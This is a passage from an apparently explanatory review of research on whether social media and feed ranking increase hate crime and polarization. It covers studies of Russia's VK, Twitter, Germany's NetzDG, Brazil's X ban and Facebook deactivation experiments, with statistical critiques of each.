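These effects are too large to take literally. By these estimates, a city with 50% more VK users than a similar city would have a xenophobic share about 39 points higher, which is more than the average share in the sample. The measurements for individual cities were very noisy because the median city had only 39 respondents, divided between two groups. The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from −0.3 to 20.4 points, so even the direction is slightly uncertain.

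When asked directly, however, people in cities with more VK users were no more likely to admit to xenophobia, and the estimates were slightly negative. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that VK increased extreme views on both sides, so xenophobes had more reason to fear disapproval. If they are right, an ordinary survey could miss a real increase in hostility. So could most experiments on feeds, because they also ask people directly about their views.

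The survey also took place about two years after VK introduced the smart feed. Ranking could therefore have contributed to the attitudes the survey measured, though it probably did not contribute to the hate crimes.

### Persuasion or coordination

Bursztyn and colleagues built a model in which a network can increase hate crime both by persuading people and by helping those who already hate to act together. In the model, people's opinions depend on their own earlier views, the views of the people they interact with, and random events. Offline they meet a random mix of people from their city, but online they spend part of their time with people who already agree with them. In the long run, the variance of opinions in a city is

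$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{1-\left(\omega+(1-\omega)\tau h\right)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the random events, $\omega$ is the weight people give to their own earlier views, $\tau$ is the share of their interactions that happen online, and $h$ is the share of online time they spend with people who agree with them. Meeting people with other views pulls everyone's opinions towards the city's average. A higher $\tau$ or $h$ weakens that pull, so opinions spread out even though the average stays the same.

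If $\omega$ is 0.9, $h$ is 0.5 and 40% of interactions move online, the standard deviation of opinions rises by 11%. The share of people beyond a point that was originally two standard deviations above average then rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, and the chance that two random people from the city are both that extreme becomes about two and a half times as large. The model predicts a larger effect on crimes with several perpetrators partly for this reason, and partly because extremists can also find local partners online.

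A ranking algorithm could raise $h$ by showing people more posts they agree with, but people can also raise it themselves by joining groups, as they could on VK.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested the prediction by using SOVA's descriptions of each attack to count the perpetrators. The table shows the estimated change in hate crime for a 10% rise in VK users, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

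| Type of crime | City with the lowest Rodina vote | City with the highest Rodina vote |
|---|---|---|
| All hate crimes, one perpetrator | −0.6% (−5.8 to 4.6) | 13.2% (−1.8 to 43.2) |
| All hate crimes, several perpetrators | −4.4% (−11.7 to 0.4) | 19.7% (3.5 to 44.0) |
| Ethnic hate crimes, one perpetrator | 0.3% (−2.4 to 4.4) | 12.2% (0.3 to 35.8) |
| Ethnic hate crimes, several perpetrators | −5.4% (−11.9 to −1.0) | 15.5% (−0.9 to 40.2) |

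In the most nationalist city, the estimated effects are larger for crimes with several perpetrators than for those with one, as the model predicts. Bursztyn and colleagues take this difference as evidence of coordination, and the effect on lone attackers as evidence that persuasion mattered too. However, the intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For ethnic hate crimes, only the estimate for lone attackers is clearly above zero. Even a clear difference would not fully separate the two explanations, because a lone attacker may also have had help online, for example in choosing a target.

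The bottom row also shows that in the least nationalist city, more VK use went with fewer ethnic hate crimes by groups, whereas the model predicts at least a small increase everywhere.

The study of protests by Enikolopov and colleagues provides stronger evidence for coordination. In December 2011, Russians in more than 100 cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. A 10% rise in VK users increased the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. These estimates predate a corrigendum published online in 2023. Bursztyn and colleagues used the corrected control variables.

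VK did not seem to turn people against the government. Support for the ruling party was higher in cities with more VK users, and a few weeks before the election people there were less likely to say they would join a protest. In larger cities, protests were rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook. Users discussed the election fraud on both networks, so the split should not have kept people from learning about it, but would have made a joint protest harder to organize.

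Of the 133 cities with protests, 87 had VK communities or events set up to organize them, and anyone with an account could read the posts. People planning an assault, unlike protest organizers, have good reason to avoid that kind of publicity. The protest study makes coordination a plausible explanation for the hate crimes, but it doesn't establish how much of the increase coordination caused.

### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States

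Twitter became popular in March 2007 at South by Southwest, an annual festival in Austin, Texas, and people who joined there helped it spread earlier in their home counties. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) used these early adopters as an instrument for later Twitter use. They found that US counties with more Twitter use had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries.

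Counties that send people to a festival in Texas could differ from others in many ways. Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) report in *The effect of social media on elections* that the variation in Twitter use caused by the festival was unrelated to election results and observable features of counties before Twitter existed. Permanent differences between counties also would not explain why hate crimes began to diverge only around Trump's campaign, unless those differences led residents to react differently to the campaign for reasons unrelated to Twitter.

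*A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis and got the same results apart from small rounding differences. An increase of one standard deviation in Twitter use was associated with a 32% rise in hate crimes. The relationship was stronger in urban areas and where more of the population was Muslim. It was weaker when counties with larger populations were given more weight, so the 32% may overstate the increase where most Americans live. The replication makes a calculation error unlikely, but it relies on the same festival-based instrument and can't show that the instrument is valid.

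Müller and Schwarz also looked at the days after Trump tweeted about Muslims. His followers posted more xenophobic tweets, cable news mentioned Muslims more, and hate crimes increased. Reactions this quick look more like the tweets prompting people who were already hostile than like opinions slowly changing. Bursztyn and colleagues make a similar point, and add that such prompts might move hate crimes to particular days without increasing the total. Because cable news also mentioned Muslims more, some attackers may have been reacting to television.

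Fujiwara and colleagues used the same festival to study voting and found that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the vote in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Twitter could have had this effect and also increased attacks on Muslims, whom Trump criticized, because very few people commit hate crimes compared with the millions who vote. Its relatively liberal content could have moved many voters slightly to the left while Trump's tweets encouraged a few people to attack Muslims.

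Neither result isolates the effect of ranking. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, around the time the hate crime effect appeared, so ranking could have contributed. But Trump's rise happened at the same time, and his followers would also have seen many of his tweets in a chronological feed. Akhtar and colleagues recommend "algorithmic adjustments" among other remedies, although the study they replicated did not vary the algorithm.

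### The January 6 attack and Trump's account

On January 6, 2021, Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol while Congress was confirming his election defeat. *Social Media vs. Democracy* (Müller, Schwarz and Shen, 2026) found that greater exposure to Twitter predicted participation in the attack, donations to anti-democratic causes, belief that the election was fraudulent and support for the rioters. The researchers used variation in Twitter use that they consider plausibly unrelated to other causes of these outcomes. After Trump tweeted doubts about the election, Twitter activity under the slogan "Stop the Steal" jumped, as did donations to him from counties with high Twitter use.

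Twitter deleted Trump's account two days after the attack on the Capitol. His supporters then posted fewer toxic political messages and "Stop the Steal" messages on Twitter, but their private beliefs about the election and their donations to Trump hardly changed. Public posts alone would have misleadingly suggested that the movement was fading. In Russia, too, people's public statements were a poor measure of their beliefs.

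Müller and colleagues attribute the drop in public messages to the attack and the deletion together. Some users may have gone quiet because the violence shocked them or because they feared arrest. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, a study of more than 500,000 users, found that misinformation declined after Twitter removed a group of accounts, but likewise could not establish how much of the decline the removals had caused. The lack of change in beliefs is easier to interpret, since it suggests that neither the attack nor the deletion persuaded many people that the election had been fair.

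*The Science of Social Media's Role in January 6* (Jackson, Hendrix and Bernard, 2024) reviewed 282 analyses and found that few examined the design of the platforms. Most mentions of recommendation algorithms and group invitations were in passing. The review attributes this partly to a lack of data. Half of the 136 analyses that used social media data relied on Twitter, which was then unusually open to researchers but has since closed that access.

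## Laws, bans and account removals as natural experiments

Outages last hours or days, but a law or ban can last for months or years, which gives people time to change their habits. A rule about content also removes only some posts, so a later fall in hate crime is more likely to be due to their removal than a fall after an outage would be.

The drawback of these natural experiments is that governments and companies usually act because something has gone wrong. Violence that has just peaked tends to fall anyway, so a rule introduced shortly after a peak can look effective even if it did nothing.

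A comparison group helps if the same crisis affected it too. The European Union banned the Russian outlets Russia Today and Sputnik in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) compared Twitter users in five EU countries with users in Britain and Switzerland, who were following the same war. All had interacted with the two outlets before the ban. The ban reduced the measured slant of tweets by EU users who were probably not bots, but the estimated effect was about 40% smaller in the second week than in the first.

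### Germany's law against online hate

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, became law in October 2017. It required large platforms to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report, and fines applied from January 2018. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied whether the law reduced attacks on refugees.

Google's Perspective software gives a text a "toxicity" score, which is roughly the share of people who would find it rude or disrespectful. After the law, the toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by about 19% among the users who had been most toxic and by 5% among followers of the AfD, compared with other users. The number of people using the regulated platforms rose by about 8% relative to other websites and countries, so the law did not drive people away from social media.

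For attacks, the researchers used 10,080 incidents from 2016 to 2019 and compared municipalities with many and few users of the AfD's Facebook page:

$$\operatorname{asinh}(A_{mq})=\theta\,U_mP_q+\beta\,X_mP_q+\gamma_m+\delta_q+\varepsilon_{mq}$$

Here $A$ is the number of attacks in municipality $m$ in quarter $q$, $U$ is AfD-page users per inhabitant, measured in standard deviations, $P$ is 1 once the law is in force and 0 before, and $X$ stands for other features of the municipality. The terms $\gamma$ and $\delta$ remove permanent differences between municipalities and changes common to all municipalities. The main estimate of $\theta$ is −0.009, which the researchers describe as a 1% fall in attacks for each standard deviation of exposure.

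These figures come from the February 2024 working paper. A 2026 revision of *Censorship in Democracy* cites a 2025 version of the study. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) still describes the law's online and offline effects as "instant".

### Why the 1% is not a percentage

For large numbers, asinh behaves like a logarithm, so a change of 0.01 in its value means a change of about 1% in the number. Unlike a logarithm, it is also defined at zero, which matters here because 52% of municipalities had no recorded attack in four years. An increase from no attacks to one can't be expressed as a percentage, but asinh gives it a value of 0.88. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros*, prove that when a treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, the size of an estimated effect on asinh of the outcome depends on the units of measurement.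 They conclude that researchers should not read it as a percentage.

The appendix to the German study includes a simpler regression on the number of attacks. In it, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.022 fewer attacks per quarter, or about 12% of the pre-law average of 0.19.

A 12% fall is harder to believe than a 1% fall. Jiménez Durán and colleagues consider 1% plausible because toxicity fell by only 5% among AfD followers. They also note that earlier work linked the same difference in exposure to a 10% higher chance of an attack in a given week. A 12% fall would mean that a modest drop in toxicity had eliminated an association of about that size.

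### Did the law work, or did the refugee crisis fade?

Attacks fell across Germany, from 0.19 per municipality per quarter before the law to about 0.10 afterwards. The regression on the number of attacks assumes that, without the law, they would have fallen by the same absolute amount in more and less exposed municipalities. But the more exposed half averaged 0.22 attacks per quarter over the four years, compared with 0.06 in the less exposed half. If the fading crisis had cut attacks by the same percentage everywhere, attacks would have fallen by about 0.10 more in the more exposed half, even if the law did nothing. That is larger than the study's estimate of the difference, which is 0.065.

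Asinh does not solve the problem, because it is nearly linear for very small numbers. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a review of the method, warns that trends parallel in levels are generally not parallel in logarithms. But the study's estimate controls for population, votes and internet access, which would remove some of the 0.10, so the calculation doesn't rule out an effect of the law.

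Two results make such an effect more plausible. First, attacks peaked in early 2016 and had fallen well before the law, but they had not fallen significantly faster in the more exposed towns. If attacks were falling by the same percentage everywhere, that difference should have appeared before the law too. Second, other things being equal, attacks fell less in towns with more AfD voters, where a fading backlash might have been expected to fade most. A Poisson regression, which compares percentage changes and can handle zeros, would test more directly whether an equal percentage fall explains the results, but the 2024 paper does not report one.

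### Are the 1% and the 250 compatible?

The study also estimates a national effect by building a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other countries that matches Germany's rate of hate crime from 2009 to 2016. From 2018 to 2020, the real Germany had 0.03 fewer violent hate crimes per 10,000 inhabitants than the synthetic one, or about 250 fewer a year.

Lithuania, which makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany, had no comparable refugee crisis, so it is a poor guide to how quickly attacks on refugees would have faded without the law. Removing Lithuania leaves the estimate almost unchanged, but much the same objection applies to the other countries. Leaving out one country at a time gives estimates from about 120 to 400 fewer crimes.

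The researchers also repeated the analysis as if each of the 21 other countries had passed the law. None had a more unusual fall than Germany's, which gives a p-value of 1/22, or 0.045. If rises count as well as falls, four other countries had changes at least as unusual as Germany's, and the p-value is 5/22, or 0.227.

The 1% compares towns with each other, while the 250 compares Germany with other countries. Putting them on the same scale requires an assumption about towns with no AfD-page users. If the law had no effect there, the average town's exposure of about 1.2 standard deviations gives these national totals:

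| Estimate | Crimes counted | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression, read as 1% | Anti-refugee incidents | About 40 |
| Regression on the number of attacks | Anti-refugee incidents | About 470 |
| Synthetic Germany | Violent hate crimes against any group | About 250 |

The estimate of 250 therefore fits poorly with a literal 1% but is compatible with the regression on the number of attacks. The agreement is only rough because anti-refugee incidents include minor property damage and the synthetic comparison includes victims who were not refugees. If attacks on refugees were already declining, both estimates could be too large.

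### Coordination, attitudes and ranking

The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. Jiménez Durán and colleagues take this as evidence that the law made it harder to coordinate attacks online. But they could count the perpetrators in only 9% of incidents. Among those, group attacks were more common than lone attacks, so the larger estimate could represent the same percentage fall.

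The law did not appear to make people friendlier to refugees. The researchers used a national survey of the same people in 2016 and 2018 to compare those who used social media at least weekly with everyone else. On an index from 0 to 1, weekly users' attitudes became 0.008 less favourable relative to the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.020 to 0.004. This interval rules out all but a very small average improvement. The result for AfD supporters was also close to zero but less precise. A few potential attackers could still have changed their minds without affecting these averages.

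The law targeted posts, but platforms may also have changed their algorithms to show German users less hateful content. Users may have written milder posts for fear of prosecution, and milder posts may have provoked fewer toxic replies. The researchers say they cannot separate these effects, so the study does not show how much ranking contributed.

### Brazil's ban on X

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for 39 days from August 30, 2024. Supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro had stormed Congress and the court in January 2023, and X had refused to remove accounts that the court accused of spreading misinformation. The timing of the block was not random. The ruling referred to the municipal elections due later that year, according to King's College London's *Regulatory disputes between Brazil and X*. The court also threatened fines of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who used a VPN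 (software that can get around a block) to reach X, according to Gazeta do Povo's *X/Twitter is banned from Brazil in the middle of an electoral race*.

Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, followed 7,471 politically engaged users from June to December 2024. They modelled the expected number of posts by user $i$ on day $j$ in month $t$ as

$$\lambda_{ij}=\exp(\alpha_i+\tau_j+\beta_tR_i)$$

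Here $\alpha$ is the user's normal level of activity, $\tau$ is the effect of anything that influenced everyone that day, and $R$ is 1 for right-leaning users. $e^{\beta_t}$ is the factor by which the ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning activity changed from June, and it was 5.8 during the ban. Both groups posted less, but many more right-leaning than left-leaning users defied the court. About 9% of users never came back, and three months after the ban ended, X was still more conservative than before the ban.

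According to the abstract of *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, bans like this "may therefore deepen polarization". The study measured who posted on X and what news they shared, so it offers no direct evidence on violence or on affective polarization, meaning how people feel about the other side.

Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random. In an earlier presentation, *Echo Chambers After the Ban* (2025), they left migration to other platforms for future research. Some users did move. *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of the rival network Bluesky, found a spike in new accounts when Brazil banned X, so left-leaning Brazilians who stopped posting on X may have been arguing just as much elsewhere.

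The ban's effect is also hard to separate from the dispute that led to it. According to a summary of the full paper, *The partisan effects of social media bans*, the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning users began to widen in mid-August, before the ban. Some left-leaning users may have been leaving because of the dispute.

### Twitter's removals after January 6

After the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, published in *Nature* in 2024, found that less misinformation then circulated among both the removed users and their followers. The study could not measure the size of the effect because the removals coincided with the events around January 6. Many people who had spread misinformation but kept their accounts also left Twitter, perhaps in protest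 against the removals or in reaction to the attack, which would have reduced misinformation further.

A fall on Twitter may also be offset by a rise on other networks. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied Gettr, a smaller network that attracted many users from Twitter. It compared 454 Gettr users whom Twitter had suspended with 1,588 who were active on both networks. The suspended users posted similar content but were five times as active on Gettr. They may have posted more because they had lost their Twitter accounts, or they may always have been more active.

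Offline outcomes avoid part of this problem because they include the effects of what people do on other platforms. The German study has this advantage because it uses hate crime figures. The extremism research organization ISD (2024) examined how the German far right used less regulated platforms to avoid the NetzDG. Any attacks planned on those platforms would still appear in the hate crime figures.

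### Government internet shutdowns

Some governments cut off the internet during unrest, often saying this will stop rumours and prevent crowds from gathering. Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), a study of shutdowns in India, found that violent protest increased after shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak suggests that peaceful protest depends more on communication, so people who cannot organize a march may turn to violence.

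The difficulty is that authorities order shutdowns where they expect violence. Suppose there are 2 violent incidents per 100 days in a district at normal times and 20 per 100 days when the police expect trouble. Suppose also that a shutdown prevents a quarter of those 20, leaving 15. Comparing shutdown days with normal days then gives

$$15-2=(15-20)+(20-2)=-5+18=13$$

The shutdown prevented 5 incidents but appears to have caused 13. The selection bias is 18 incidents, the difference that would have existed without any shutdown. Controlling for a district's usual level of violence does not remove this bias, because the authorities are responding to something new, such as a rumour or a planned march.

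Bias can also make shutdowns look better at reducing violence than they are. If officials cut internet access only after the worst night of a riot, violence will probably fall the next day anyway. Shutdowns often come with curfews and extra police, which may reduce violence, and they make it harder for witnesses and journalists to report what happened.

Accidental outages avoid the selection problem because nobody chooses when they happen. Some governments also shut down the internet during national exams to stop cheating. The school calendar sets those dates, so comparing violence on exam days with and without a shutdown would be a fairer test than studying shutdowns during riots.

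## Experiments that pay people to leave a platform

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a random group of users to stop using a platform for a time and compare them with users who stay. An outage or a ban, by contrast, cuts off everyone in a place at once, at a time researchers don't choose. In the United States, people who left Facebook for a few weeks knew less about the news, but their feelings towards the other party hardly changed. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left came to think worse of other ethnic groups.

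### How a deactivation experiment works

The largest experiment of this kind took place before the US presidential election of November 2020. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes parallel experiments on the two platforms, which academics ran with Meta, the owner of both. Meta paid for the study but could not block publication, and the academics had the final say on the analysis.

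Meta placed invitations in users' feeds. People who clicked had to say whether they would leave the platform for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150. Only those willing to leave could take the first survey. The final sample also excludes people who used the platform for 15 minutes a day or less.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Clicked on the invitation | 673,388 | 319,271 |
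| Agreed to take part and to leave | 52,821 | 51,955 |
| Final sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |

A random 27% of participants then got the six-week offer, and the other 73% got the one-week offer. The six-week group was smaller because it cost more. Both groups spent the first week away to keep the procedure the same, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks away.

Meta switched off the accounts, but participants could give up the payment and log back in at any time. During those five weeks, about 15 to 20% of the six-week group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the other group. The researchers used the random offer as an instrument to account for the people who went back. The offer cut use by about 83%, so the estimated effect of leaving completely is about a fifth larger than the raw difference between the groups. This estimate applies only to people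 who would leave for $150.

The main survey ran in the two weeks after the election, and another ran in December. About 90% of the Facebook participants completed the November survey, and completion rates differed by only two percentage points between the groups.

In an earlier experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much money they would want for leaving the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They then compared leaving with staying among the roughly 1,700 users who would accept less than $102.

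### Knowledge, opinions and feelings in the United States

Both experiments measured two kinds of polarization. Issue polarization is how closely people's opinions on questions such as immigration and policing line up with their party's. To measure affective polarization, the 2020 study averaged three gaps between people's ratings of the two parties, one for their supporters, one for their candidates and one for the intelligence of people on each side. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, of leaving Facebook.

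| Outcome | Before the 2018 midterms | Before the 2020 election |
|---|---|---|
| News knowledge | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Issue polarization | −0.10 | Not significant, and no larger than 0.04 in either direction |
| Affective polarization | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones. The drop in 2020 was a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They may also have become slightly better at rejecting misinformation, such as the claim that millions of ballots in the 2020 election were fraudulent, but that improvement (0.04 standard deviations) was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The two changes partly cancelled out, so the study's overall knowledge index hardly moved.

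The two experiments disagree on issue polarization, since the 2020 result rules out an effect as large as the 2018 estimate. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people encounter political argument during a presidential election whether or not they use Facebook, or because the choice of issues mattered. The 2018 estimate may also have been too high by chance, because its sample was less than a tenth the size of the 2020 sample.

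The results for affective polarization are closer together. The 2020 estimate for Facebook just passes the usual 5% significance threshold on its own (p = 0.049). But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each platform, and about one of those 16 tests would pass by chance even if leaving had no effect. The estimate was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, the Instagram estimate was almost identical, and the 2018 estimate was also a reduction, so a small reduction is more likely than none.

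An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be about one degree if the gap in warmth between the parties had a standard deviation of 30 degrees. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so five weeks away from Facebook would undo about a year and a half of that growth. Whether the effect is small depends on whether a longer absence would do more, which the experiment cannot show. By the December survey, after participants had been free to return for about a month, there was no significant effect.

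An average effect near zero can also result from opposite changes in different groups. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and may have reduced it among strong Republicans. Allcott and colleagues point out that this could happen if both groups moved towards Democratic positions.

Leaving either platform had no significant effect on how legitimate people thought the election was, although Facebook seemed to lower heavy users' confidence in it. Participants regained their accounts the day after the vote, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the "Stop the Steal" posts that followed. It therefore excludes much of the content that might have contributed to the attack on the Capitol.

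Experiments in other elections gave similar results. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, found no overall effect of leaving Facebook on political or social polarization. Before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers offered half of 4,971 participants money to leave Facebook for two weeks. Zengin's *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything* reports little evidence of drastic harm from Facebook among the 4,278 who remained in the study.

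### Leaving Facebook during genocide remembrance

In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) preregistered the prediction that a week without Facebook around July 11 would make people in Bosnia and Herzegovina friendlier towards other ethnic groups. On that date each year, the country commemorates the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys in 1995. Arguments about the war intensify around the anniversary, and many Bosnian Serb officials deny that the killings were genocide.

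The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements, choosing people who followed at least one news or political page and hardly used Twitter or Reddit. They randomly assigned 556 people, of whom 353 completed the study, including 159 in the group that left Facebook from July 7 to 14, 2019. A script checked this group's profiles twice a day. More than 98% stayed away, and the researchers excluded those who came back and ignored a warning.

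Contrary to the prediction, regard for other ethnic groups was 0.24 standard deviations lower among those who left, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.45 to −0.03. Most of the change came from two of the index's five measures, warmth towards other groups and willingness to cooperate with them. People's ratings of other groups' character traits barely changed. As in the United States, those who left knew less about the news. They were also less anxious.

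One weakness of Asimovic and colleagues' experiment is that people learned their group before confirming that they would take part. About 40% of those told to leave Facebook did not finish the study, compared with 25% of those told to stay. Dropout alone could produce the result if the dropouts among those told to leave were about 0.37 standard deviations friendlier to other ethnic groups than average and the dropouts in the control group were typical. Asimovic and colleagues found that the two groups' dropouts had largely similar characteristics at the start, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. The 2020 experiment had less of this problem because it asked people whether they would leave before assigning them to a group.

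### Why offline company may matter

A person who leaves Facebook spends the time on something else, so the experiment measures the difference between Facebook and whatever replaces it. In the Bosnian study, participants most often reported spending more time with friends and family. During a week of remembrance, that may have meant long conversations about the war with people from the same ethnic group.

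The effect should then depend on where someone lives. Suppose 15% of a user's Facebook friends belong to other ethnic groups. If the user spends an hour at the local café instead of on Facebook, their contact with those groups falls in a town where the groups make up 3% of the population and rises in a town where they make up 40%.

Asimovic and colleagues tested this idea using the 2013 census. One of their measures of a town's diversity is the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups:

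$$D=1-\sum_k s_k^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of the population in group $k$. A town split 90 to 10 between two groups scores 0.18, and one split evenly scores 0.5. Leaving Facebook clearly worsened views of other groups in the less diverse half of the sample and had no significant effect in the more diverse half. Two other measures of diversity gave the same pattern, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and each half contained fewer than 200 people.

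The researchers also examined the Facebook friend lists that 134 participants shared, and guessed the ethnicity of about three-quarters of the names. Leaving Facebook seemed to do more harm to people with more ethnically diverse friends there, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Conciliatory news on Facebook is a less likely explanation, because most articles on the leading Bosnian news pages that week emphasized division.

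This contrasts with the model that Bursztyn and colleagues used for hate crime in Russia, in which people meet a random mix of people from their city offline and like-minded people online. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, the people they meet offline are like-minded too, and they may meet a more diverse group on Facebook than offline.

The follow-up in Cyprus, another ethnically divided country, only partly supports this account. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) used the same design and found no significant overall effect on views of other groups. As in Bosnia, the effect of leaving depended on how diverse people's offline networks were, but only among those who took part in 2021. Because this subgroup pattern appeared in both studies, the offline explanation is worth testing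 in a larger sample. The harmful average effect in Bosnia, however, may be specific to that week and place, or partly due to chance.

### WhatsApp in Brazil

WhatsApp has no ranked feed, and posts spread when users forward them to friends and groups. Brazilians rely on it so heavily in daily life that asking them to give it up entirely was impractical. In a study of more than 700 users before the 2022 presidential election, researchers instead asked a random group to turn off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio for three weeks, and not to open such files manually. Most misinformation on WhatsApp spreads in these formats.

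A few days after the vote, participants looked at four true and four false headlines and said which they had seen before and which they believed. According to *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), the treated group's recall of false rumours was 0.38 standard deviations lower. Their recall of true stories also fell, but by much less.

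The experiment clearly changed what people saw, but on average it did not change how well they judged the headlines, how they felt about voters for the other candidate, or what they thought about the issues. People who received many political messages got better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely received them got worse.

*Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) reports a larger follow-up around the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, with 2,220 people in the final sample. For four weeks, some participants again avoided media files, and others limited WhatsApp to five minutes a day. They saw fewer rumours, less news and less uncivil talk, and they felt better, but their political attitudes did not change meaningfully.

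These experiments test whether exposure changes attitudes, which is one step in the chain from ranking to violence. A few weeks of seeing less false and hostile material did not change most people's views. Ranking might still have an effect if it changed exposure for years, or if it mainly affected a small group of heavy users.

### A test in 23 countries

Most deactivation experiments come from rich Western democracies, and the Bosnian result suggests that their findings may not hold elsewhere. In *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks. They will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups, and well-being, and will compare countries by income, inequality and level of democracy.

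The study is a registered report: the journal *Nature* reviewed the methods and provisionally accepted the paper before the main data collection, so it can't later reject the paper because the results are dull or unwelcome. Pilots with 894 people in three countries helped refine the design. The researchers have withheld the pilot results because they want academics and the public to predict the findings first. The main data collection was due to run throughout 2026, and no results appear to have been published by early December.

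With 8,000 people in two equal groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. Each country would have only about 350 people, about as many as in the Bosnia study, so an effect in a single country would have to be about 0.30 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make smaller effects detectable in both cases. The study should therefore estimate the worldwide average well, but its estimates for individual countries are likely to be very uncertain.

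### What the design misses

The people in these experiments are unusual. In the 2020 study, about 1 in 530 invited Facebook users ended up in the final sample, and those who did were more liberal and more interested in civic content than Facebook users generally. Allcott and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, but weighting cannot make up for the absence of people who would never accept the offer, and those people may matter most for violence. For example, someone who runs a political group on Facebook may refuse $150 to leave it, and Asimovic and colleagues doubt that Bosnians who use Facebook to spread hatred would join a study by an American university.

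The surveys also use direct questions about attitudes. These may miss hostility that people will not admit to, as they seem to have done in Russia.

Participants' friends stay on the platform, too. A simple way to write this is

$$Y_i=aF_i+b\bar F_i$$

where $Y$ is person $i$'s hostility to the other side, $F$ is that person's own use of Facebook and $\bar F$ is the average use among the people around them. Paying one person to leave changes $F$ but hardly changes $\bar F$, so the experiment estimates $a$. Closing Facebook would change both and have an effect of $a+b$. If a man leaves Facebook but hears its rumours from his brother at dinner, $a$ could be close to zero while $b$ is large. Politicians and news outlets would also go on writing for Facebook's audience.

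*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomized trials are neither necessary nor sufficient to establish causation, because social interaction on these platforms produces feedback and system-wide effects. The evidence from the German outages has statistical problems, but the outages cut off whole towns or the whole country at once. They could therefore have reduced attacks even though one person leaving a platform barely changes that person's opinions.

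These experiments also measure only the effect of recent use, on people whom earlier use may already have changed. Most participants in both groups had probably used the platform for years, so any lasting effect of that use on their views would appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. Researchers would need to study people who had never joined Facebook to learn what growing up without it would do.

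Finally, leaving a platform removes all of it, as an outage does. Participants in the 2020 study could still use Messenger and WhatsApp, but they lost their friends' posts, groups and news pages along with the ranking. If ranking made people more hostile and contact with varied friends made them less hostile, the two effects could cancel out. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only the feed. The same collaboration with Meta did this in 2020 by giving other users a chronological feed.

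## Experiments that switch the ranking algorithm on or off

On Facebook and Instagram, three months with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization. On X, people who switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks moved towards conservative opinions, but people who switched away from it did not move in the other direction.

### Three months without ranking on Facebook and Instagram

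The Facebook and Instagram test was part of the 2020 collaboration with Meta. Guess and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Meta gave a random group on each platform a feed with the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual ranking. The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both affective and issue polarization (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

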